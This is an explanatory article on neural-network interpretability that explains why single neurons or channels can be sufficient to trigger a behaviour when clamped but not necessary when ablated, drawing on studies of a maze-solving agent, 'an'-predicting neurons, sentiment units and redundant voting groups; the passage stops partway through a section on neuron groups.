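# Sufficient but not necessary: single neurons and backup circuits in neural networks

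## What it means for a neuron to be sufficient or necessary

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many small computing elements called neurons. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons, and nobody specifies what any one neuron should do. To find out what a neuron does, researchers hold it at a chosen value or remove its contribution while the trained network runs, and measure how the output changes.

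Researchers call an element sufficient for a behaviour if setting it to a specified value produces the behaviour on inputs where it would not otherwise occur. They call it necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear on inputs where it would otherwise occur. In trained networks, an element often has one property without the other, so an element that can switch a behaviour on may not be needed for it.

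For example, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers an agent through mazes towards a piece of cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Eleven of these channels have positive values at the cheese's location. The researchers changed just one of the 32,768 numbers, setting it to +5.5 in channel 55, which is one of the eleven. The agent then often walked to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

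Removing the channels' information about the cheese had a weaker effect. The researchers overwrote all eleven channels, including channel 55, with values recorded in mazes where the cheese was elsewhere. They tested this in 200 mazes, at the square where the agent must choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, where the cheese had been during training. The agent's most probable move changed in only 40% of the mazes. Some of the unchanged moves probably had nothing to do with the cheese, since this agent sometimes heads for the corner anyway. But moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than editing all eleven channels, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other parts that track the cheese, which they had not found.

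In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) identified six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of them barely affects the prediction, but removing several at once starts to disrupt it.

### The parts of a network

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result, called its activation. Neurons at the same stage of the computation form a layer. In a convolutional network, such as the maze-solving one above, a channel is a grid of activations that all respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. "Channel" can also mean one coordinate of the list of numbers a layer produces.

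Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each of its layers has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads, each of which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), contains neurons of the kind just described and works on each token position separately. Both parts add their results to a running sum, the residual stream:

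new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Below, "unit" means any part that a researcher can intervene on alone, whether a neuron, a channel, an attention head or a whole layer.

Often the behaviour of interest is the entire set of next-token probabilities, and then researchers need a single number for how much an intervention changed it. The usual choice is the KL divergence. For original probabilities P and altered probabilities Q it is

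D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) ),

summed over all tokens i. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical. If a model gave two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an intervention levelled them to 0.5 each, the divergence would be about 0.37. Removing all six "an" neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99 in Shilov and colleagues' tests, a very large change; removing six random neurons usually produced a divergence near zero.

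### Clamps and ablations

To clamp a unit is to hold its activation at a chosen value regardless of its inputs. Causal theory's notation for this is the do-operator, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies to transformers. The expression do(U = c) means that a constant c replaces the rule that normally computes U. The network then computes everything after U as usual, using the new value.

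An ablation clamps a unit to remove its contribution, and researchers must choose the value to clamp it to. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over many inputs, and resampling ablation sets it to the value it took on some other input. Suppose a unit sits near 5 on every input and varies by a few tenths with the content. Zeroing it removes the content along with a constant that later layers may rely on, so the damage overstates the importance of the unit's information about this input. Mean ablation keeps the constant. Resampling uses a value the unit really takes, but it may bring in information from the other input, so the choice of that input matters. When Mini and colleagues resampled the eleven channels from mazes with the cheese in the same place, the preferred move changed in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was elsewhere.

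Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that the field has no consensus on which ablation method is best. The choice matters more in some cases than in others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared zero and mean ablation on groups of neurons that automated methods had picked out as important. With one selection method, the average necessity score was 0.49 under both. With another, two Llama-3.2-3B models scored 0.36 and 0.39 under mean ablation and 0.49 and 0.48 under zero ablation. Conclusions about individual units are more sensitive to the ablation method than such averages. The post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* traced which attention head fed a feature. Under zero ablation, removing head 3 cut the feature by 57% and removing head 6 cut it by only 12%, but mean ablation gave a different answer.

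### Two tests with different starting points

Let B(x) measure the behaviour on input x, and let θ be the level at which a researcher counts the behaviour as present. Then:

- the sufficiency of unit U at value c is the share of inputs with B(x) below θ on which B(x | do(U = c)) reaches θ;
- the necessity of unit U under ablation value a is the share of inputs with B(x) at or above θ on which B(x | do(U = a)) falls below θ.

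The sufficiency test activates a unit on inputs where the behaviour is absent, while the necessity test removes the unit on inputs where the behaviour is present. The rest of the network is in a different state in the two cases, so the result of one test is only weak evidence about the result of the other.

Sufficiency and necessity are matters of degree, and both depend on the threshold and the set of inputs, which a statement like "neuron X is necessary" leaves out. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.6, the neuron counts as necessary with a threshold θ of 0.7 but not with one of 0.5. When Shilov and colleagues remove all six neurons, the model's predictions get worse on most prompts ending in "an" but hardly change on stock phrases such as "to give you an", where "example" follows almost automatically. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024),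 a practical guide to this kind of experiment, limits such findings to the distribution of prompts used to obtain them.

The clamp value may matter most. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis on a related maze game with three keys and a gem, describes clamping one channel at one location. Different values sent the agent to different objects, but most of the values that worked were well above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activity. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found the same problem in a language model. They tested a feature that other researchers had published and used to make the model decline questions about people and films. The feature had a strong effect when pushed far outside its natural range, but it barely changed how often the model declined when set to values it takes on ordinary inputs.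 An extreme clamp therefore shows that a unit can control a behaviour, but not whether the network normally produces the behaviour that way.

Che and Li propose a version of both measures that avoids extreme values. They pair each input that produces the behaviour with a matched input that does not, and call the average difference in behaviour the natural contrast. Copying the unit's value from the first input into the second ("installation") reproduces some fraction of that contrast, and this fraction measures sufficiency. Copying in the other direction ("removal") eliminates some fraction of it, which is evidence of how much the network depends on the unit. A fraction of 1 means that the unit's natural value accounts for the whole difference.

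"Sufficient" has other meanings in this literature. Shilov and colleagues call a group of neurons sufficient when the prediction survives the ablation of the other MLP neurons in the same layers. Their six "an" neurons easily pass this test, with a median divergence of 0.053 when only they and four permanently active neurons remain out of 86,016. But the six keep their natural values, on inputs where the behaviour already occurs, so the test cannot replace a clamp. "Sufficient" can also mean that a neuron carries enough information to make a prediction. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, re-examined a well-known "sentiment neuron" that its discoverers had credited with enough information to predict whether a review is favourable. Removing the neuron from a sentiment classifier made only a marginal difference, and a classifier given 100 random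 neurons did better than one relying on the sentiment neuron. Below, "sufficient" always refers to the clamp.

The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" came from neuroscience, where researchers inhibit a circuit to test whether it is necessary and activate it to test whether it is sufficient. Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, objects that activating a circuit reproduces a behaviour in the context the experimenter has set up but does not explain how the behaviour arises naturally. The objection also applies to artificial neural networks, though there researchers can record the whole context and repeat it exactly.

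### OR gates and AND gates

Two logic gates, OR and AND, are the simplest systems in which sufficiency and necessity differ. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, while an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are.

| Unit A | Unit B | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the OR gate, the output is absent only in the top row. Clamping A to 1 there produces the output, so A is sufficient. Ablating A in the bottom row, where both units are active, moves the system to the row above, where the output is still 1, so A is not necessary. The AND gate gives the opposite results. Clamping A to 1 in the top row leaves the output at 0 because B is still 0, so A is not sufficient. Ablating A in the bottom row removes the output, so A is necessary.

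Whether A is sufficient or necessary depends on B's activity. In the OR gate with B silent (second row), A is necessary, and in the AND gate with B active (third row), clamping A is sufficient. So "sufficient but not necessary" describes a unit together with its partners' activity on the inputs tested.

A researcher who ablates units one at a time will find the members of an AND gate but miss those of an OR gate when both members are active. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, 2025) attributes the incompleteness of the circuits that standard search methods return to OR gates (a circuit is a set of units, with their connections, that together carry out a behaviour). The paper combines ablation with the reverse procedure, in which the researcher damages the network and then restores units. Restoring a single unit brings the output back if the unit belongs to an OR gate,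 but not if it belongs to an AND gate.

Some researchers have stopped relying on single ablations for this reason. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of language models, found in a preliminary check that ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour tied to it. The study instead uses steering, which adds signal along a feature's direction and works whether or not other features carry the same information. Steering is a reasonable way to find out what a feature can do, but it doesn't measure whether the feature is necessary.

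Real units seldom match a gate exactly. Che and Li fitted a direction in the activations of two models, Llama and Gemma, that separates known from unknown people and titles. In Llama, installing the direction had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, as with an OR gate. In Gemma, removing it had the stronger effect and installing it had a weak one, which is closer to an AND gate. But when they damaged Llama at an earlier point and then restored the direction, little of the behaviour returned, whereas with a pure OR gate it would have recovered.

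### Direct and total effect

In the gates, B keeps its value when a researcher ablates A. In a network, B may be in a later layer and read A's output, so ablating A also changes B. The direct effect of ablating a unit is the change in the network's output when all later units are held at their original values. The total effect is the change when later units respond to the ablation.

Suppose the logit of some word is A + B, where B = 2.5 − 0.5 × A. On a certain input A is 3, so B is 1 and the logit is 4. Setting A to zero while holding B at 1 lowers the logit to 1, a direct effect of −3. If B can respond, it rises to 2.5, so the logit drops only to 2.5 and the total effect is −1.5. Suppose also that the highest logit among the other words is 2. Judged by the total effect, A is unnecessary for the choice because the model still picks the original word, although it would have picked the other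 word if B had been held at 1.

Necessity as defined above measures total effect, because the rest of the network still runs after an ordinary ablation and can respond to the change. The direct effect has to be calculated separately. This takes little computation in a transformer, because the residual stream is a sum to which each layer adds its output. McGrath and colleagues pass one layer's output alone through the unembedding, with the normalising factor fixed at its original value, to get what that layer adds to each logit. A large direct effect with a small total effect shows that later units offset the loss, but not why they did.

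### Overdetermination, preemption and Pearl's probabilities

Philosophers encountered these difficulties long before researchers began ablating neurons. Under an old test, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) illustrates two situations in which this test fails. In overdetermination, several causes act at once and each would have been enough alone, as when two people shoot a victim at the same moment. Neither shot passes the test, because the victim would have died from the other. In preemption, one cause acts and prevents another from acting. For example, a bank refuses Alice a loan because she is a woman, so it never checks her credit. Her gender caused the refusal but fails the test, because her credit is bad and the check would have led the bank to refuse her anyway.

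A standard solution to the loan case, due to the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, is to hold part of the actual situation fixed while changing the suspected cause. If Alice's gender changes but the bank still doesn't perform the check, it grants the loan, so discrimination is the cause. Freezing later units to measure a direct effect works the same way, by preventing the second cause from taking effect.

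*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies both notions to neural networks and concludes that ablation-based methods probably miss many of the components that matter, with no way of telling how many. It adds that in preemption, a simple ablation would find the active cause but miss the backup until the active cause is gone. If the backup took over perfectly, ablation would miss both, since removing the active cause would change nothing. The claim that ablation finds the active cause fits neural networks because takeovers there tend to be partial. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, attention heads that compensate for a damaged one usually restore less than was lost.

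The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined necessity and sufficiency as probabilities, in a way that covers all these cases. His probability of necessity is the chance that the effect would have been absent without the cause, given that both occurred. His probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred. These match the two tests defined earlier, except that Pearl also conditions on whether the cause was present. They are hard to estimate for human patients, because researchers can't observe the same person both treated and untreated at the same time, but they can run a network on the same input with and without the cause.

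Suppose A and B are each active half the time, independently. In the OR gate, A has a probability of sufficiency of 1, because the output is absent only when both are inactive, and clamping A on then always produces it. A's probability of necessity is the chance that B is inactive when A is active, which is 0.5. In the AND gate, A's probability of sufficiency is 0.5 and its probability of necessity is 1. But redundant units usually respond to the same inputs, as the eleven cheese channels do. If B is active on 95% of the occasions when A is, A's probability of necessity in the OR gate falls to 0.05, while its probability of sufficiency stays at 1. Activating A then always produces the output, but silencing A rarely removes it.

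Preemption, where B stays inactive until A fails, can produce the same two probabilities. The probabilities therefore show that the pattern is consistent, but not which mechanism produces it. Researchers have proposed four explanations. The first is that the unit is a control point, where changing a single value can redirect later computation even though the network has other ways to produce the same behaviour. The second is that many units push the output in the same direction at once, so losing any one of them doesn't change the result. The third is that backup units, which matter little while the primary ones work, take over after damage. In the Hydra effect, for example, a later attention layer contributes more after researchers ablate an earlier one. The fourth is that much apparent backup comes from units that oppose a signal in the undamaged network and oppose it less when the signal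 weakens.

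## The view that one neuron can control a behaviour

According to the control-point account, setting one unit to a suitable value can redirect a network's later computation, much as stimulating a single "command neuron" in some animals sets off a whole movement.

### How one value can redirect a network

Each MLP neuron in a transformer has a fixed output direction, a list of numbers learned in training, one for each coordinate of the residual stream. An active neuron multiplies this direction by its activation and adds the result to the stream. Every later attention head and MLP neuron takes weighted sums of the stream's coordinates, so a change in one activation can affect thousands of later units.

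Call the neuron's activation a and its output direction v. A later unit with weights w then receives

input = a · (w·v) + R,

where R is everything the rest of the network contributes. Suppose that w·v is 1, that R varies between −3 and 3 from text to text, and that the behaviour appears when the input exceeds 2. On ordinary text the neuron's activation stays between 0 and 1. If a researcher clamps it to 10, the input is at least 7 and the behaviour appears on every text. If the researcher ablates it, the input drops by at most 1, which matters only when R is between 1 and 2. The neuron is therefore sufficient at the value 10 but rarely necessary. No backup has to step in to produce this result. The clamp is simply ten times larger than anything the neuron does by itself.

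Other architectures allow similar effects. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries its internal state forward, so a clamped unit can influence every later step. In a convolutional network, an edited activation affects nearby positions in the next layer and eventually the output.

### Early demonstrations, 2017 to 2023

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network of 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was trained only to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. One unit nevertheless came to track sentiment. After the network processed film reviews from IMDB, this unit's values formed two clusters, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. A cut-off between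 the clusters classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%.

Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote new reviews. The printed samples are enthusiastic with the unit at 1 ("Best hammock ever!") and mostly complaints with it at −1, though some of the complaints also contain praise. This may be because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They report no success rate and did not test the network with the unit removed.

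In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest tested the effect of leaving out the sentiment neuron. They fitted new classifiers to the final state of the same trained network, using all the units, all except the sentiment neuron, or the sentiment neuron alone. The table shows the percentage of reviews each classifier labelled correctly on four datasets.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
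|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset except one, where accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also deleted neurons cumulatively, starting with those the classifier weighted most heavily. Accuracy did not fall to the level reached with the sentiment neuron alone until about 100 neurons were left.

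These results show that other units carry much of the same information, but they don't show what the network would write without the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest left the network intact and deleted the neuron only from the features passed to a classifier, which could learn new weights for the remaining units. Neither paper tested both the clamp and the deletion on the same behaviour, since the clamp was tested on writing and the deletion on classification.

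In 2023, Miller and Neo studied what determines whether GPT-2 Large, a language model from OpenAI, produces "a" or "an". The correct article depends on a word that the model has not yet produced. They wrote a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree, for which the model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they changed the apple tree to a lemon tree, the model gave "a" a higher probability than "an". They then reran the lemon prompt many times, each time copying in the activation of a different neuron in layer 31 from the apple prompt. Copying neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference between the two prompts, measured as the gap between the logits of "an" and "a". Copying the whole MLP layer recovered 49%.

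This neuron's output direction closely matches the unembedding vector for "an", so its activity raises the logit of "an" directly, with hardly any contribution from later units. It is active on the word before "an", so it helps to predict the article rather than merely responding to it. Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more active the neuron was, the more often the model predicted "an", and at the highest activations "an" was always the top prediction.

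That relationship is a correlation, and the copying experiment used a single pair of prompts. Recovering half of the gap may also not be enough to make "an" the model's first choice. Miller and Neo reported no ablation of the neuron, so it is still unclear whether the neuron is necessary. They found other neurons whose directions match "an" fairly well, and they suggest that the model may use these on some prompts. The six "an" neurons in Llama are a clearer example of several neurons sharing a task.

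In the maze agent, Mini and colleagues clamped channel 55 alone and then all eleven cheese-tracking channels together. Their removal test, described earlier, overwrote all eleven at once. To measure how much control the clamps gave, they took the cheese out of the maze and edited channel 55 to target each square in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading straight to the target, so that long paths were not penalised for their length. On 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels raised it only to 0.695.

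Clamping one channel thus gave nearly as much control as clamping eleven, although the clamp values differed (+5.5 for the single channel and +1.0 for each of the eleven) and both were tuned to work well. Control was partial in both cases. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach, so the edit seems not to fully override the agent's tendency to head for that corner.

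Removing the cheese signal from all 128 channels had a stronger effect. Mini and colleagues recorded the channels with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. In 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to move towards the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect, perhaps because the cheese already in the maze produced a strong enough signal.

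### Searching for control points

These early cases began with a unit or behaviour that had caught someone's attention. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, automated the search. Given a prompt and the model's output, their method looks for a small set of neurons which, held at fixed values, preserve that output when the prompt changes. It works in four steps:

1. Edit the prompt by deleting or replacing words, and record each neuron's activation on every version.
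2. Take each neuron's largest recorded activation and multiply it by 6.5 to get its clamp value.
3. Go through the neurons in order of their estimated contribution to the output, keeping a clamp only if it increases the share of edited prompts that still give the original output. Stop when this share reaches 90%.
4. Try releasing each clamp in turn, and drop any that the set can do without.

On Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the method needed an average of 1.53 neurons for a sentiment task and 2.82 for completing factual statements. Clamping these neurons preserved the original output on about 92% of the edited prompts in both tasks. When Yu and colleagues skipped the search and clamped the neurons with the highest estimated contributions, the results were much worse. On the sentiment task, clamping the top three preserved the output in 46% of cases, and clamping the top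 ten did so in only 31%. A neuron's estimated contribution therefore poorly predicts how well it can control the output.

Neurons can be sufficient to preserve an output or, in a stronger sense, to produce one that would not otherwise occur. Yu and colleagues tested the stronger sense with language choice. They used a few Chinese prompts to find neurons that keep the model writing in Chinese, then clamped those neurons while the model completed English prompts. The model switched to Chinese in 89.4% of cases, compared with 60.4% when they instead asked for Chinese in the prompt.

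The neurons in this study belong to a replacement model, in which components trained to imitate parts of the original model make its computation easier to interpret. Yu and colleagues also did not test necessity. In step 4, a released neuron returns to the value its inputs give it while the other clamps stay in place, so this step is not an ablation.

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained agents to move along a track and stop in a reward zone. On half of the trials nothing marked the zone, so the agent had to work out its position from its speed. Hawes and Nolan silenced neurons and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. Changing fewer than 2% of the neurons, chosen by this measure, shifted the stopping place predictably. When they instead chose neurons by their contribution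 to the network's main activity patterns, they had to change more.

They tested the selected neurons by setting their output to zero and by multiplying it by 0.3 or 2.25. Few studies in this literature both silence and amplify the same neurons. But the researchers had picked these neurons for their effect when silenced, so this is not a case of neurons that can control a behaviour without being needed for it. It does show that a few neurons can have an outsized influence in a network where most neurons help represent the agent's position.

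### How hard one neuron has to push

A clamp value that works for one neuron may have no effect when applied to another, or may reduce the output to nonsense. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) proposes a common scale, based on the fact that later units in a transformer receive a normalised copy of the residual stream. Normalisation removes the stream's length and keeps its direction, so an intervention matters only to the extent that it changes the stream's direction.

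Let r be the stream at the neuron's layer and v the neuron's output direction. Liu adds t times v to the stream and calls t the dose. The result is measured by its alignment with v, the cosine of the angle between them. An alignment of 0 means that the two are at right angles, and an alignment of 1 means that the stream points entirely in the neuron's direction. The dose at which the added vector is as long as the stream itself is the coherence budget:

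B = length of r / length of v.

If the stream has length 100 and v has length 0.5, for example, the budget is 200. Before the intervention, v is usually almost at right angles to the stream, so the stream and the added vector form the two short sides of a right triangle. With g = t / B, the alignment is then

alignment = g / √(1 + g²).

This is a saturation curve, which rises almost in proportion to the dose at first and then flattens as it approaches 1. It matched Liu's measurements in six models to two decimal places. The match confirms the geometry but does not show how the dose affects behaviour. To account for behaviour, Liu adds two thresholds, the trigger, where the behaviour changes, and the ceiling, where the text becomes repetitive or scrambled. One neuron can control a behaviour coherently if its trigger lies below its ceiling.

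In Alibaba's language model Qwen3-4B, Liu found a neuron in layer 25 that switched the output from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts. Switches of this kind occur at an alignment of about 0.3, where the added vector is a little under a third as long as the stream. Another neuron, in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, makes the model multiply instead of add, so it would answer "3+4=" with 12. The table shows this neuron's effect as the dose increases, with doses calculated from the formula above.

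| Dose, as a multiple of the budget | Alignment | Output for an addition problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | the sum |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | switches to the product |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | the product |
| 1.13 | 0.75 | starts to break down |
| 1.55 | 0.84 | collapse |

Small changes to the language neuron have almost no effect on the output, so ranking neurons by gradient, which estimates the effect of such changes, puts it in the bottom few per cent. Liu explains that the output layer barely responds to the direction the neuron writes in, but the layers in between amplify a large change. GPT-2's "an" neuron, by contrast, affects the logit directly. The explanation also fits two neurons near the end of the Qwen networks, which had no effect at any intervention strength that left the text coherent. Liu attributes this to there being too few layers left to pass the signal on.

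Liu acknowledges that the rule about the two thresholds is close to a definition. Its value depends on predicting the thresholds in advance, which works better for the ceiling than for the trigger. In tests on random neurons from five Qwen and Llama models, each model's average collapse point was between 1.37 and 1.65 budgets, but the trigger still has to be measured. Liu also predicted whether control would be possible for fifteen neurons linked to another behaviour. Eleven predictions were correct, one more than if Liu had answered "yes" every time.

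Gemma models are an exception. Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 normalise an MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how far one neuron can turn the stream. Liu found that no clamp value raised a single neuron's alignment above 0.19, well below the level that triggers a change of language. Yet Yu and colleagues used WASD to switch the language of Gemma-2-2B with a handful of clamps. Both findings may hold, because WASD clamps units of a replacement model and can clamp several at once. If so, the WASD result is weak evidence that a single one of Gemma's own neurons can control the language.

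### Natural and unnatural clamp values

The main objection to the control-point account is that most of the clamp values are far larger than any the unit reaches on its own, so the unit may play little part in the behaviour on ordinary inputs.

The objection clearly applies to WASD, which clamps neurons at 6.5 times the largest recorded activation. Yu and colleagues warn that too high a multiple can exaggerate one neuron's importance and hide the combined effect of many. They guarded against this by choosing the multiple that gave the best results, but that doesn't keep the values natural. The +5.5 edit to channel 55 is also doubtful, because Mini and colleagues tuned the value by hand in one maze to make the agent follow the edit.

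Liu's measurements also support the objection. Even the neurons selected as controllers usually start with an alignment near zero, so their normal output is a tiny part of the stream. Changing the language requires an alignment of about 0.3. A few neurons start much higher, two of them at 0.24 and 0.36, but Liu does not list the language or arithmetic neuron among them. The language neuron's very small gradient suggests that its ordinary variation has little effect on which language the model uses.

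Defenders of this view can answer that a neuron can also control behaviour when its activation stays within its natural range. GPT-2's "an" neuron is the best single-neuron example. Miller and Neo copied the neuron's activation on the apple prompt into the lemon prompt, which moved the model halfway from "a" towards "an".

The sentiment neuron probably partly meets the standard. Radford and colleagues scale the units' states to between −1 and 1 for classification, so their clamps appear to be at the ends of the normal range. Holding the unit there for an entire review is less natural, because its value usually changes over the course of the text.

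The remaining evidence concerns groups of neurons. When Mini and colleagues overwrote the eleven maze channels, they used values from real mazes, and in some of their examples the agent went to where the cheese had been in the other maze. The eleven channels together could therefore control the agent with values in their natural range, but there is no comparable result for channel 55 alone. Hawes and Nolan's changes to a few neurons were also moderate, at most 2.25 times the normal output. They also clamped the two main activity patterns of the whole network to values typical of a particular place on the track. With values from the reward zone, the agent stopped all along the track, and with values from far away it never stopped. Each neuron's activity stayed within its usual range, but the pattern that controlled the agent was spread over many neurons.

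None of these cases yet shows a single neuron that reliably switches a behaviour on at a value it takes naturally. The "an" neuron comes closest, accounting for half of the effect on one pair of prompts. A similar test of Liu's language neuron would take its value from when the model is writing Chinese, copy that value in while the model is writing English, and check whether the output changes language.

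## The view that many neurons share the behaviour and any one can be spared

A neuron can also be sufficient without being necessary because other neurons support the same behaviour at the same time. On this account, when one neuron is ablated, the others carry on as before, without anything taking over its role, and together they still provide enough support for the behaviour.

### Five units and a threshold

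Suppose a behaviour appears whenever the total support for it exceeds 1, and five units each add 0.4, for a total of 2. Removing one unit leaves 1.6 and removing two leaves 1.2, so the behaviour still appears. Removing three leaves 0.8, and the behaviour disappears. A researcher who ablates the units one at a time will find that no single unit is necessary, although the five are necessary as a group.

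If all five units are silent on an input, clamping one of them to 1.2 produces the behaviour. Clamping it to its natural value of 0.4 does not, because it takes three units at their natural values to reach 1.2. The voting account is therefore compatible with the control-point experiments, where most successful clamps were far above the unit's normal range.

In general, if n units each add w and the threshold is θ, the behaviour survives the loss of k units as long as

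(n − k) · w > θ.

When the contributions are unequal, a unit is necessary if it contributes more than the surplus, the amount by which total support exceeds the threshold. In the example the surplus is 1. If one unit added 1.2 and the other four added 0.2 each, the total would still be 2, but the large unit would be necessary because removing it would leave only 0.8, below the threshold of 1.

Even without a sharp threshold, removing one of several equally important units can barely change a network's output. Suppose a language model is choosing between two words, and each of five units adds 2 to the gap between their logits. With all five units active, the favoured word has a probability of 0.99995. This falls to 0.9997 with one unit removed, 0.98 with three removed, and 0.5 with all five removed.

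### Finding groups of neurons without choosing a behaviour

Shilov and colleagues found their six "an" neurons with a method called neuron community discovery, which searches for groups of neurons that work together across many prompts. Nobody specifies in advance what the groups should do. The search has three steps:

1. **Attribution.** For each of about 10 million prompts, take the token ŷ that the model considers most probable. Score each MLP neuron at the last position of the prompt by |h · ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h|, where h is the neuron's activation. The score estimates how much the log-probability of ŷ would change if the activation went to zero. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
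2. **Co-occurrence graph.** Connect two neurons if they both make the list on at least five prompts, and do so far more often than their separate frequencies would predict (a z-score of at least 8).
3. **Community detection.** Use the Leiden algorithm, which divides a graph into densely connected groups, at six settings from coarse to fine. Pool the results and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.

Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, most of which rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts and would otherwise keep turning up. They then tested the remaining groups on another 10 million prompts. Let C be a group, S a set of layers that contain some of its members, and p the model's original next-token probabilities. Each test sets certain neurons in S to zero at the last position and measures the KL divergence from p.

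| Test | MLP neurons removed in S | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | the members of C | D(p ‖ p without C) ≥ 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | all except the always-on neurons | D(p ‖ p without S) ≥ 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all except C and the always-on neurons | D(p ‖ p with only C) ≤ 0.2 |

A group explains a prompt, in their terms, if it passes all three tests with the same set of layers. The layer test is needed because some layers contribute little to some predictions. If removing all the neurons in those layers changed nothing, any group would pass the sufficiency test.

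### Inside the "an" group

The six "an" neurons are in six different layers, from layer 2 to layer 14. Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8,000 prompts ending in the article "an". The model's top prediction on these prompts had an average probability of 0.57.

| MLP neurons removed in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the first choice's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six "an" neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
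| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model's top prediction is "essential". Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial", which should follow "a" rather than "an".

Removing the six neurons alone produced a larger divergence than removing nearly all the neurons in the same layers, although Shilov and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable. The difference may arise because some of the other neurons make words like "crucial" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

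To see how the six contribute to the behaviour, the researchers tried all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests. Each of the six is in a different layer, so the table identifies them by layer.

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
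| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the prediction by itself, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which neurons have unequal votes that can partly replace one another.

Every run started from a network in which the other MLP neurons in the six layers, about 86,000 of them, were already ablated. The experiment therefore establishes that any five members of the group can produce the behaviour without the sixth in that ablated network, but not what happens when one member is removed from an otherwise intact model. There, the other neurons might add to the group's effect, which would make each member even easier to spare, or counteract it, which would make each member more important.

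Removing the neuron in layer 14 cannot have made the other five members more active, because a transformer computes its layers in sequence and those members all come earlier. Any support they provide was already there, as the voting account requires. However, units after layer 14 remained in place and may have responded to the loss. The layer 5 neuron is a less clear case, because the members in layers 8 to 14 could have become more active after its removal, and a KL divergence doesn't show whether they did.

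### Groups that cannot spare a member

Another group, seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, helps the model copy names from earlier in the text. In one prompt about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model repeats "Delta" when the file is mentioned again, but without the group it continues with the generic word "location". In the same kind of reduced network as before, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

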